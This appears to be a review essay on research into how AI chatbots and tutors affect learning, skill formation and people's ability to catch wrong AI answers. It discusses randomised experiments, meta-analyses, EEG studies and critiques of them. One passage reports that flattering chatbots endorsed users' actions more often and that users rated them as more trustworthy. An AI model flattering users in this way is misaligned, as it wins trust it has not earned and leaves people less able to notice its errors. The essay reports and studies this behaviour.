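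The records on study time and the test results also come from different groups of students, so the researchers could not show that the students who rushed through practice were the ones who later failed. The Chinese study, by contrast, followed the same pupils from homework to exam.

McGraw Hill also has an interest in the result. Four of the five researchers work for the company, and the fifth has interned there. A finding that chatbots undermine learning could help it sell practice software, and the researchers recommend using more problems that are hard to hand over to AI, a kind ALEKS already offers. But the finding is awkward for the company too. ALEKS selects what students should do next by estimating what they know, and the researchers acknowledge that it may count a chatbot's knowledge as the student's.

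## Experiments on what people can do alone after learning or working with AI

The Chinese pupils decided for themselves whether to use AI, so something else may have lowered their marks. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. After using AI, people did worse on their own in some experiments and better in others.

### A chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in Turkish classrooms

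The best-known experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. They assigned each of about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 in total, to one of three groups.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils' grades.

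The groups differed only during practice. One group had just textbooks and notes. Another also had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4, which would usually give the answer if asked. The last group had a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints but never the full solution, and to ask pupils for their own work before helping. Teachers had also given this version the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

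| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Chatbot | Hint-giving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than without AI. On the exam, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those without it. The 17 percent gap is 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.35 SD. It looks large as a percentage partly because everyone's marks were low.

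The chatbot might have misled pupils, since GPT-4 solved these problems correctly only 51 percent of the time, or pupils might have copied its answers and missed the practice. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani and colleagues, presents evidence for copying. When GPT-4 tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, pupils lost marks on that problem but did no worse on the matching exam problem. They also lost about as many practice marks to GPT-4's arithmetic slips as to its faulty reasoning, although pupils reading the solutions should have caught some of the slips. Their most common message was a request for the answer. The arithmetic slips may have lowered exam marks slightly, however, so GPT-4's errors could have caused some of the harm.

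Pupils misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning, a magazine for teachers, that he had expected the tutor group to beat the pupils without AI.

### Undergraduates with the same study time

Contractor and Reyes gave American undergraduates 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay. They also used an ordinary chatbot that would do the work if asked. Access to AI helped by 0.28 SD at first and 0.21 SD a week later. These averages include the roughly 30 percent of students with access who didn't use it. The estimated gains for those who did are larger, at 0.41 and 0.30 SD.

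In the second session, everyone also wrote another essay without help, answering a different question on the same topic. Graders rated the essays of students who had been allowed to use AI 0.24 SD higher, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. Nobody had told the students to expect more tests, and only 5 percent had looked anything up in the meantime, so revision between the sessions cannot explain the gain.

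Students without AI spent 53 percent of their 35 minutes writing and taking notes. Access to AI cut this share by about 5 percentage points, and nearly all of that time went to reading and searching instead. Students with AI most often asked the chatbot to explain a concept. A research assistant read every conversation and sorted the users by whether they had worked with the AI, had it do the work for them, or done both. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations (SDs).

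| What students had the AI do | Share of users | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test at once | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain and help | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| Write for them | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

Few students had the AI write for them, so their test scores could easily be due to chance. The drop in their essay scores is harder to attribute to chance. It was 1.78 SD worse than the change among students who used AI for explanations, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 70 tries.

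Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model. A student cares about the essay's quality and about what she learns, and both take effort. An AI that explains things makes each minute of reading more productive, so she reads more. Before AI, even a student who cared only about her grade had to learn something to earn it. An AI that writes the essay removes that reason to work, because it gives her a good essay however little she knows.

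The experiment measured how much students learned in a fixed time. Outside a laboratory they can stop early, and many people use AI in order to finish sooner. The total learned is roughly

learning = minutes studied × learning per minute,

and the experiment held the minutes constant. Students without AI improved by 1.02 SD during the session, and AI added 0.28, so learning per minute rose by about 27 percent. If learning is proportional to time, an AI user who cut study time by more than about 22 percent (1 − 1.02/1.30) would learn less than a student without AI. The Chinese pupils cut their homework time by about 30 percent. The first minutes of study usually teach more than the last, so the true break-even point may be somewhat higher, but the calculation shows how the same chatbot could help in the laboratory and harm at home. Contractor and Reyes accordingly do not claim that widespread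 use of AI will raise learning.

### Programmers learning a new library

Workers also learn on the job, usually with less time and no teacher. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, describes an experiment with 52 mostly junior programmers. They knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They wrote two small pieces of code with Trio, and some were randomly assigned an AI assistant that could produce the correct code at any time. Everyone then took a quiz, which they knew was coming.

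The programmers with AI scored 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it scored 67 percent. The gap was 0.74 SD, although with 52 people the true gap could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes faster, though that difference could be due to chance.

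Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them into six patterns.

| How the programmers used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
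| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33 percent. The other twelve averaged 69 percent, almost the same as the programmers without AI. Using AI for explanations therefore seems to have avoided the loss without producing any gain. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the better or more curious ones may have been more likely to ask questions. A blogger also notes in *Opinionated Read*, on sicpers.info, that the comparison between patterns includes no test of whether chance could explain the difference.

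The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* gives the most detailed criticism, arguing that the experiment compared people who had tools with people who had none. Participants worked on a website built for job interviews, apparently without the automatic code completion that programmers normally use, and the researchers told them to work as fast as possible. In trial runs, people without AI kept running out of time because of syntax details, until the researchers added notes on them. The reviewer concludes that the experiment cannot show whether AI impairs learning.

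That conclusion is too strong. Poor tools and time pressure should have left the programmers without AI less time to learn about Trio, yet they scored higher. The time pressure may, however, have pushed the AI users to delegate more than they would on an ordinary working day. The reviewer's point about the quiz is stronger, because the quiz came minutes after the task and so could not show whether the difference would last. Anthropic acknowledges this limit.

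In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from work they hand over, but doubts that this makes them worse off. Half the AI users had retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, and the rest were 25 percent faster than the programmers without AI. Faster programmers complete more tasks and may learn more in total, though one who learned only 75 percent as much from each task would need to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. Goedecke does not know whether programmers complete enough extra tasks, and suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand.

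The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model that could only chat. Newer coding agents write and test whole programs with little supervision, and Anthropic expects them to affect skills more. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this, reporting that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

### Lawyers, support agents and a business problem

Other experiments on working adults are more encouraging. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by David Autor and co-authors with 133 patent lawyers. An AI drafting assistant improved the junior lawyers' work more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, however, mainly the seniors benefited, and the juniors did no better on average than juniors who had not had the assistant.

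Perhaps senior lawyers can tell what is good about a draft and use it themselves next time, while juniors accept the draft without seeing why it works. The experiment did not test this explanation. Juniors did not gain skill on average, but there is no report that they lost any.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced resolved 30 percent more. When system outages forced agents to work without it, those who had been using the assistant kept part of their gain.

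*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests why the agents may have learned when the Turkish pupils did not. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use the lesson in the next conversation, whereas a pupil who copies a solution learns little about why it works. The assistant had also learned from the company's best agents, so it showed novices how skilled colleagues handled a problem. But the company introduced the tool in stages instead of assigning it at random, and the outages are weaker evidence than a planned test. People can also learn to answer customers partly by imitation, which is less true of solving equations.

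*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, studied several documents, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions without AI about the cause of the problem and the contents of the documents.

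AI raised the scores of people with less education by 1.24 SD and those of people with more education by 0.83 SD, which closed three-quarters of the gap between them. When they then worked without AI, the less educated participants who had used it still scored 0.17 SD higher than similar people who had not. The better educated had a small gain that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit disappeared when people stopped using AI, but neither group did worse than similar people who had not used it.

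The researchers also divided the AI users by how much they relied on the assistant and how much time and effort they put in. People who relied heavily on it tended to write good replies whether or not they worked hard. Only those who relied heavily on it and also kept working did much better on the later questions. Because participants chose how much effort to put in, this comparison has the same weakness as the programmers' six patterns. The questions also covered only the case that people had just read, and Cruces and colleagues avoid calling them a general test of skill.

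### What the pooled estimates add

Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 SD from 14 other experiments. The margin of error runs from 0.08 to 0.29, so the gain is probably not due to chance. An average is useful only if the experiments tested the same question, and this is the most relevant estimate so far because it leaves out scores that people earned while they could still use AI.

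*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses and estimated a gain of 0.14 SD, with a margin from −0.18 to 0.47, which is consistent with moderate harm as well as a large benefit. The results depended heavily on whether students could use the AI during the test, which some of the studies allowed.

Another review, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no statistically significant differences between subjects, types of task, course lengths or versions of ChatGPT. These factors may still matter, because groups of studies can differ in several ways at once.

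The average of 0.19 SD is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Many experiments test tutors that researchers built for teaching, while pupils mostly use whatever chatbot is on their phones. Some compare AI with another good method instead of normal teaching. The experiments usually last minutes or weeks, and people take part under supervision.

### Why the results conflict

The main experiments differed in whether the AI gave answers, whether study time was fixed, how expert the users were and how soon people were tested without AI. The table shows the difference in unaided performance between people who had learned or worked with AI and people who had not.

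| Experiment | Did the AI give answers? | Time | Users | Unaided test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, chatbot | Yes | Class period | School pupils | Same session | −0.2 SD |
| Bastani, tutor | Hints only | Class period | School pupils | Same session | About 0 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes, if asked | Up to 35 minutes | Undergraduates new to the topic | At once and a week later | +0.28, then +0.21 SD |
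| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | Up to 35 minutes, told to hurry | Programmers new to the library | Minutes later | −0.74 SD |
| Autor | Drafts | Three months of work | Junior and senior lawyers | Later task | Gain mainly for seniors |
| Brynjolfsson | Suggested replies | Ordinary work | Support agents | During outages | Part of the gain kept |
| Cruces | Yes, if asked | Up to an hour | Adults with more or less education | At once | +0.17 SD for the less educated |

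The best-supported explanation for why results differ is whether people delegated the work to AI, because some experiments randomly assigned how people used it. In Turkey, the tutor group scored about 0.18 SD higher on the exam than the chatbot group, with the same model and the same lessons. Contractor and Reyes identified five other such experiments. A required sequence of prompts raised later scores by 0.78 SD, written advice by 0.22 SD, and required note-taking by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. But in one experiment, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ChatGPT. In another, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

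The last result suggests that delegation is not the only factor, since students who stop pasting questions into AI do not necessarily start thinking about them. These experiments also mostly show that one way of using AI is better than another, not that it is better than using no AI. The Turkish tutor, for example, was clearly better than the chatbot but no better than a textbook.

Delegation helps explain why an ordinary chatbot harmed the Turkish pupils and helped the American undergraduates. Most of the pupils asked for answers, while most of the undergraduates asked for explanations. The tasks may have led them to do so, since a pupil can copy the answer to a maths problem in seconds, but an essay on gene editing requires some knowledge of the subject. Another possible reason is that the undergraduates attended a selective college, had an average age of 20, and had volunteered for "a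 study on learning".

Study time cannot explain the difference between the Turkish and American experiments, because both set a period for the work. It is a good explanation for why the American laboratory result differs from the Chinese homework data. Researchers still need to test directly whether saving time turns a learning gain into a loss, by letting half the students leave when they finish and making the others stay.

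**Expertise.** The evidence is mixed. Senior lawyers kept more of their gain than juniors, which fits the calculator studies, where pupils who already knew arithmetic were safest. But the less educated Argentines kept more than the better educated, new support agents seem to have learned from their assistant, and in China the strongest pupils lost most. These studies also do not separate beginners who lack the basics of a subject from those who are merely new to a job, so how expertise changes the effect remains a guess.

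**The delay before the test.** Only the American experiment gave everyone a planned second test after a week. The gain looked smaller by then, but the researchers could not rule out that it had stayed the same. Nobody knows whether the Turkish pupils' loss would have faded in a week or grown as later lessons built on what they had missed. Riva and colleagues note that most studies of AI and learning cover minutes to weeks. People can also score worse on an immediate test because they are annoyed at losing the tool, even if they have learned the material.

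The type of test may matter too, although few researchers have compared tests directly. The American undergraduates and the Argentine adults answered questions about material they had read, which a good explanation can teach quickly. The Turkish pupils had to solve problems and the programmers had to find errors, skills that people mostly learn through practice. This difference would explain why AI helped in two of these experiments and harmed in the other two. It fits less well with *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI can help people learn to write, a skill that also takes practice, even if they put in less effort.

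### Tutors that hold back the answer

If delegating work to AI causes the harm, the obvious remedy is an AI that won't do the work. There is good evidence that AI can teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people. Those who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, similar to those who got help written by human tutors, while those who got no help improved by about 2 percent. Riva and colleagues describe another trial, in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from a well-taught class. The researchers had designed that tutor around established teaching methods, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

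In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), British researchers had human tutors on an online maths platform check messages drafted by Google's LearnLM before pupils saw them. The tutors approved the vast majority without changes. The trial offers little evidence on lasting effects, because pupils switched between kinds of support. The researchers want to follow pupils who stay with one kind for several months and test them with outside exams.

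AI tutors can also choose better exercises. Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung worked with ten high schools in Taipei on a five-month Python course in which every pupil had an AI tutor. For half of the pupils, an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of the problems to their progress. The rest went from easy to hard in a standard order. Pupils with the adjusted order did 0.15 standard deviations better on the exam, according to *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, published by the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The institute puts this at six to nine months of extra learning by some estimates, but by Baird and Pane's conversion it would be closer to three months. Since both groups had the tutor, the result shows that well-chosen problems help, but not whether the pupils would have learned as much without AI.

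A tutor that gives too little help leaves a pupil stuck, but one that gives a little more each time can end up supplying the whole solution. The Turkish tutor's instructions allowed it to reveal the next step if a pupil was still struggling, so a patient pupil could have got the whole answer one step at a time. That may be one reason its users did so well in practice but no better on the exam. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), no earlier study had looked at whether such tutors change their help as a pupil stays stuck.

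A tutor that gives hints also works only if pupils use it. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher and a member of the research staff stood in the classroom to stop pupils from opening other websites. A pupil doing homework alone can switch to an ordinary chatbot when the hints become tiresome, and newer chatbots get far more school maths right than GPT-4 did in 2023. Schools could test whether the tutor helps in these conditions by giving it to some pupils to use at home for a term, without restricting their phones, and comparing their marks on supervised exams with those of pupils who did not get it.

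## Telling good answers from bad ones

Someone who can no longer solve an equation or draft a contract alone may still manage with an AI if they notice when its answer is wrong. The more work people delegate, the more they depend on this judgement, and the worry is that delegating weakens it too. Public discussion relies on three studies from 2025. One used workers' reports of their own effort, one was correlational, and one measured electrical activity in the brain. None shows a lasting loss.

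### Workers' reports and a correlation

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who solve problems or handle information for a living. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work and reported how much critical thinking they did each time. According to Riva and colleagues, workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

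Lee and colleagues' survey did not test anyone's skills, but Al-Sibai (2025) covered it in Futurism under the headline *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. The article quoted the paper's warning that automation can leave people "atrophied and unprepared", a passage in which Lee and colleagues were restating Bainbridge's argument about automation. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) similarly objects that reports of reduced effort describe an experience and do not demonstrate a loss of skill.

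Making less effort can also be sensible. A social worker who asks a chatbot to shorten a routine email has little to think critically about, though Lee and colleagues were most concerned about such routine, low-stakes tasks. The harm would come if the habit carried over to the rare case that needed attention. A survey is a poor way to find out whether it does, because a worker who missed an error would not know they should have thought harder.

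Michael Gerlich studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores, as *PAUSE* (2026) summarises. The link was strongest among younger people. It was also "mediated" by cognitive offloading, which means that a statistical model could explain the link if AI use leads people to offload their thinking and offloading weakens it. The data would also fit the reverse order, in which people who dislike hard thinking offload more and so use more AI. Gerlich measured everyone only once, so he could not tell which came first. The journal later published a correction to the paper.

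### Brain recordings of people writing essays

The study that attracted the most attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), came from the MIT Media Lab. It divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tool. TIME reported that they were 18 to 39 years old, came from the Boston area and wrote on questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each group worked the same way for three sessions. Later, 18 of the participants came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT.

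While participants wrote, the researchers recorded the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). They calculated how closely the signal at one electrode followed the signal at another, which they call connectivity. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Neon Vagabond's blog post *Seriously?*. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt".

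The difference in quoting is too large to be chance, but it isn't surprising, because people remember little of a text they didn't write, just as they remember less of an artwork after photographing it. The result supports the first claim in the chain, that people think less when a machine can do the thinking for them. Only the fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, could show that they had lost an ability.

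In that session, the former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, give several reasons to distrust this result. The 18 people were writing on questions they had already answered in an earlier session, so familiarity could have changed their brain activity, and no comparison group answered a familiar question with its usual tool. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* is also inconsistent about memory, which matters for judging whether the tool does lasting harm. In one place it reports that people who had switched from ChatGPT to no tool quoted their essays more accurately than people who had switched the other way, but its discussion reports the opposite.

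Other criticisms apply to the whole experiment. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data and did not clearly explain how they corrected for so many. If ChatGPT made no difference, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Kosmyna and colleagues also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so the counts do not measure how active any brain was. By this count, the ChatGPT group had more beta-band connections than the group without tools. Lower connectivity might also reflect a shift of attention or lower motivation.

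Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search-engine group quoted their own essays as well as the group without tools did. They take this as evidence against cognitive debt, because people who relied on a tool lost nothing. This result counts against the idea that any outside help is harmful, but it is compatible with the narrower worry about chatbots, since people using a search engine still write the essay themselves.

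Kosmyna and her team had conceded some of these points before the comment appeared. Their project page, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, describes the findings as preliminary and lists among the limitations a small sample from one area, a single chatbot and a single kind of task. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025), they answer "No!" to the question of whether chatbots make people "dumber", and ask journalists to avoid words such as "harm" and "brain damage". They say they released the paper before peer review to get feedback quickly. These replies don't address the objections to the statistics. The paper's abstract also encouraged the reading they reject by stating that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

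### Accepting answers that are wrong

One direct way to test discernment is to give people some wrong answers and count how many they catch. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five.

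In the first of their three experiments, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 238 of them a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident explanation. The table shows how many puzzles people got right, including those on which they had a chatbot but did not consult it. It also covers the third experiment, in which some people earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right.

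| | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 percent of the time and wrong ones 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure overstates how much they relied on the chatbot, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. People without AI got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, so many who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the damage.

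Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which people delegate a step but keep thinking. To separate the two, they looked at the cases in all three experiments where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73 percent of these cases the person gave the chatbot's answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 20 percent the person rejected it and got the puzzle right, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining cases the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

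This method cannot distinguish people who copied the answer unread from people who read the explanation carefully and were convinced by it. It counts both as surrender, though only the first group had stopped thinking. Telling people to think harder won't help those who already thought carefully and were fooled.

Shaw and Nave also propose that AI is a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this theory to managers. The experiments do not depend on the theory, since people who treated the chatbot like a well-informed friend would have produced much the same results.

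**When deferring pays.** Access to the chatbot added 25.2 points to people's accuracy when it was right and cost them 14.3 when it was wrong. It therefore helped on average if it was right more than

14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3) = 36 percent of the time.

Even this chatbot, which was wrong on about half the puzzles, raised average accuracy from 46 to about 51 percent. Chatbots that aren't rigged to give wrong answers do far better on such puzzles, so someone who follows them without checking will usually gain, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best policy. But confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65 out of 100 among people without the chatbot to 77 among those with it, and people who had received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. In medicine or law, a confident person with a wrong answer can do serious harm before anyone finds the mistake.

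**Pay and feedback.** With money at stake and immediate feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious. This is good evidence that people can tell good answers from bad ones better than they usually do, though few people outside a laboratory learn within seconds that they were wrong. Pay and feedback also raised the scores of people working without AI, by 22 points. As the table shows, people whose chatbot was wrong still scored about 19 points lower than people without one, compared with about 12 points lower when there was no pay or feedback. The unaided scores rest on one puzzle per person, so the apparent widening of the gap could be chance, but the gap clearly did not disappear.

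A 30-second limit had the opposite effect in the second experiment, cutting accuracy without AI from 47 to 33 percent. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong fell from 20 to 12 percent.

### Who catches the errors

People who reported more trust in AI on a questionnaire followed more of its wrong answers. People who did well on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed demanding thought, did better when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, those who said they enjoyed demanding thought also consulted the chatbot less. This supports the reverse reading of Gerlich's correlation, in which a person's way of thinking determines how much they use AI. But earlier chatbot use could have shaped those traits, so the question remains open.

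Trust in AI might matter less if people trusted the right systems, but research cited by Riva and colleagues found that users rated more flattering chatbots as more trustworthy. The chatbots in that research endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In a separate experiment with 1,500 people, however, a flattering model still improved participants' decisions on questions with an objective answer.

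Riva and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people without it, but worse than whichever was stronger alone, the person or the AI. This suggests that people can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones, since if they could, they would beat both by keeping the AI's good answers and replacing the bad ones. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, presumably because they knew enough to see where it went wrong. As AI improves, fewer people will have that advantage.

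All of these studies measure judgement while people are using AI. They show that people often accept its wrong answers, which researchers call overreliance, but they don't show that using AI weakens people's judgement. Someone who accepts a wrong answer today may have been just as easy to mislead before chatbots existed.

### Four weeks of help with spotting fake news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested whether people's unaided judgement changed over a month of AI help. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated. Of the 105 adults recruited online in the United States and Britain, 67 finished the study and passed its attention checks.

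The participants did three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged four items alone and then discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web. If they were wrong, it tried to persuade them of the right answer, and they could change their judgement afterwards. At the end of each session, they judged new items alone. The researchers had tested the chatbot in advance and removed the six items it misjudged, so it was unusually reliable. When participants started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81 percent of conversations, and when they started out right, they almost always stayed with their answer.

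| What changed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same items, after talking to the AI compared with before | +21.3 |
| Unaided judgements at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (margin −15.3 to +1.7) |
| Unaided judgements of new items just after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

The first row matches earlier research in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The second row is the fairest test of lasting skill, because participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Their accuracy had not improved, and the small fall could be due to chance.

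The result in the third row alarmed people. Participants got steadily worse at judging new items straight after a conversation with the chatbot, and almost all of the decline came from failing to recognise fabricated items. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the AI to verify things became less vigilant. But accuracy had mostly recovered by the start of the next session, so they think brief dependence on the tool or tiredness explains at least part of the decline.

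The main difficulty is that everyone in Rani and colleagues' study used the AI, whereas Strömberg and colleagues could compare Chinese pupils who used AI with pupils who never did. Suppose people without AI had also lost 15 points by the third session, because they were bored or because the later sessions happened to contain harder fabrications. The AI would then have done no harm. If practice had instead improved their accuracy by 5 points, the harm would have been about 20 points. The study is consistent with either case, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't rule out that the AI taught people something, since people without it might have declined more.

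Participants' own impressions were no more reliable than those of the Turkish pupils who misjudged what they had learned from a chatbot. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical but later feeling that the AI was helping them. Yet the group's unaided judgement showed no detectable improvement on average. Others noticed that they were leaving the work to the machine, and one wrote, "I was fairly passive in this process."

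Trattner proposes a stricter test. Researchers would randomly assign people to check claims with an AI, to check similar claims without it, or to do something unrelated for the same length of time. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Trattner calls the difference between two groups on this test the "epistemic transfer effect". If the AI group did worse than the group that practised alone, they would have learned less, but they might still have improved. If they did worse than the group that did something unrelated, that would be a stronger sign of harm.

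Other experiments that Trattner cites suggest that AI help does not inevitably weaken judgement. People became worse at telling true headlines from false ones while using an AI that gave imperfect fact-checking advice. But in a fast-changing decision task, people benefited from AI help and researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards. Because the tasks differed, neither result is enough to predict the effect of a month of AI fact-checking.

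### Whether people can learn to catch mistakes

Careful teaching can improve discernment in general. Rani and colleagues cite research in which lessons on common fallacies made people better at recognising fake news, and other work in which people believed fewer false headlines after a prompt to stop and reflect. Online games that teach the tricks of misinformation are also meant to give people a skill they can apply to new claims.

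Most experiments on helping people catch an AI's mistakes change the software rather than teach the people. Riva and colleagues describe software designed to slow people down before they accept a recommendation. It reduced overreliance, but users liked it less, which gives companies little reason to adopt it. Trattner describes a 2026 experiment by Liao and Sundar that gave people a misleading assistant and tested ways of getting them to verify its answers. People trusted the assistant less when their version let them or made them take steps to check what it said. Neither result shows that this caution lasts or carries over to an ordinary chatbot.

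The form of an explanation may matter too. In another experiment that Trattner cites, an AI recommended exercises and explained its choices. People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with an alternative then did better without help than people who saw explanations of the choice alone. They were tested immediately, so it is unclear how long the advantage lasts.

Rani and colleagues looked for similar patterns in their participants' conversations. When the chatbot asked more guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse at recognising fabricated items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards (correlation 0.29). Teachers would expect this, since effort during practice often helps later. But the researchers tested many conversational strategies, and this result was barely statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. They also found that people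 did worse afterwards when the chatbot had asked how confident they were, which is surprising given the usual advice to reflect on one's own certainty.

Trattner took part in a study that tested people twice, some time apart, after they had used verification tools with different designs. The difference between the designs at the later test was too uncertain to support a conclusion. He therefore recommends comparing two versions of the same assistant, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that first shows the evidence and asks for the user's own judgement. A trial like this that tested users a month later on an ordinary chatbot's errors would show whether learning to judge first makes people better at spotting mistakes or only slows them down.

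### Checking requires the knowledge that delegating replaces

It is hard to teach people to check an AI's answers, because they need to know something about a subject to recognise a wrong answer in it, and they usually gain that knowledge by doing the kind of work they are now handing over. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on people who build software by describing what they want to an AI, cites research showing that non-experts don't know enough to judge what the AI contributes. Non-experts may not discover a problem until somebody else has to change the program. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also fell furthest behind in finding errors.

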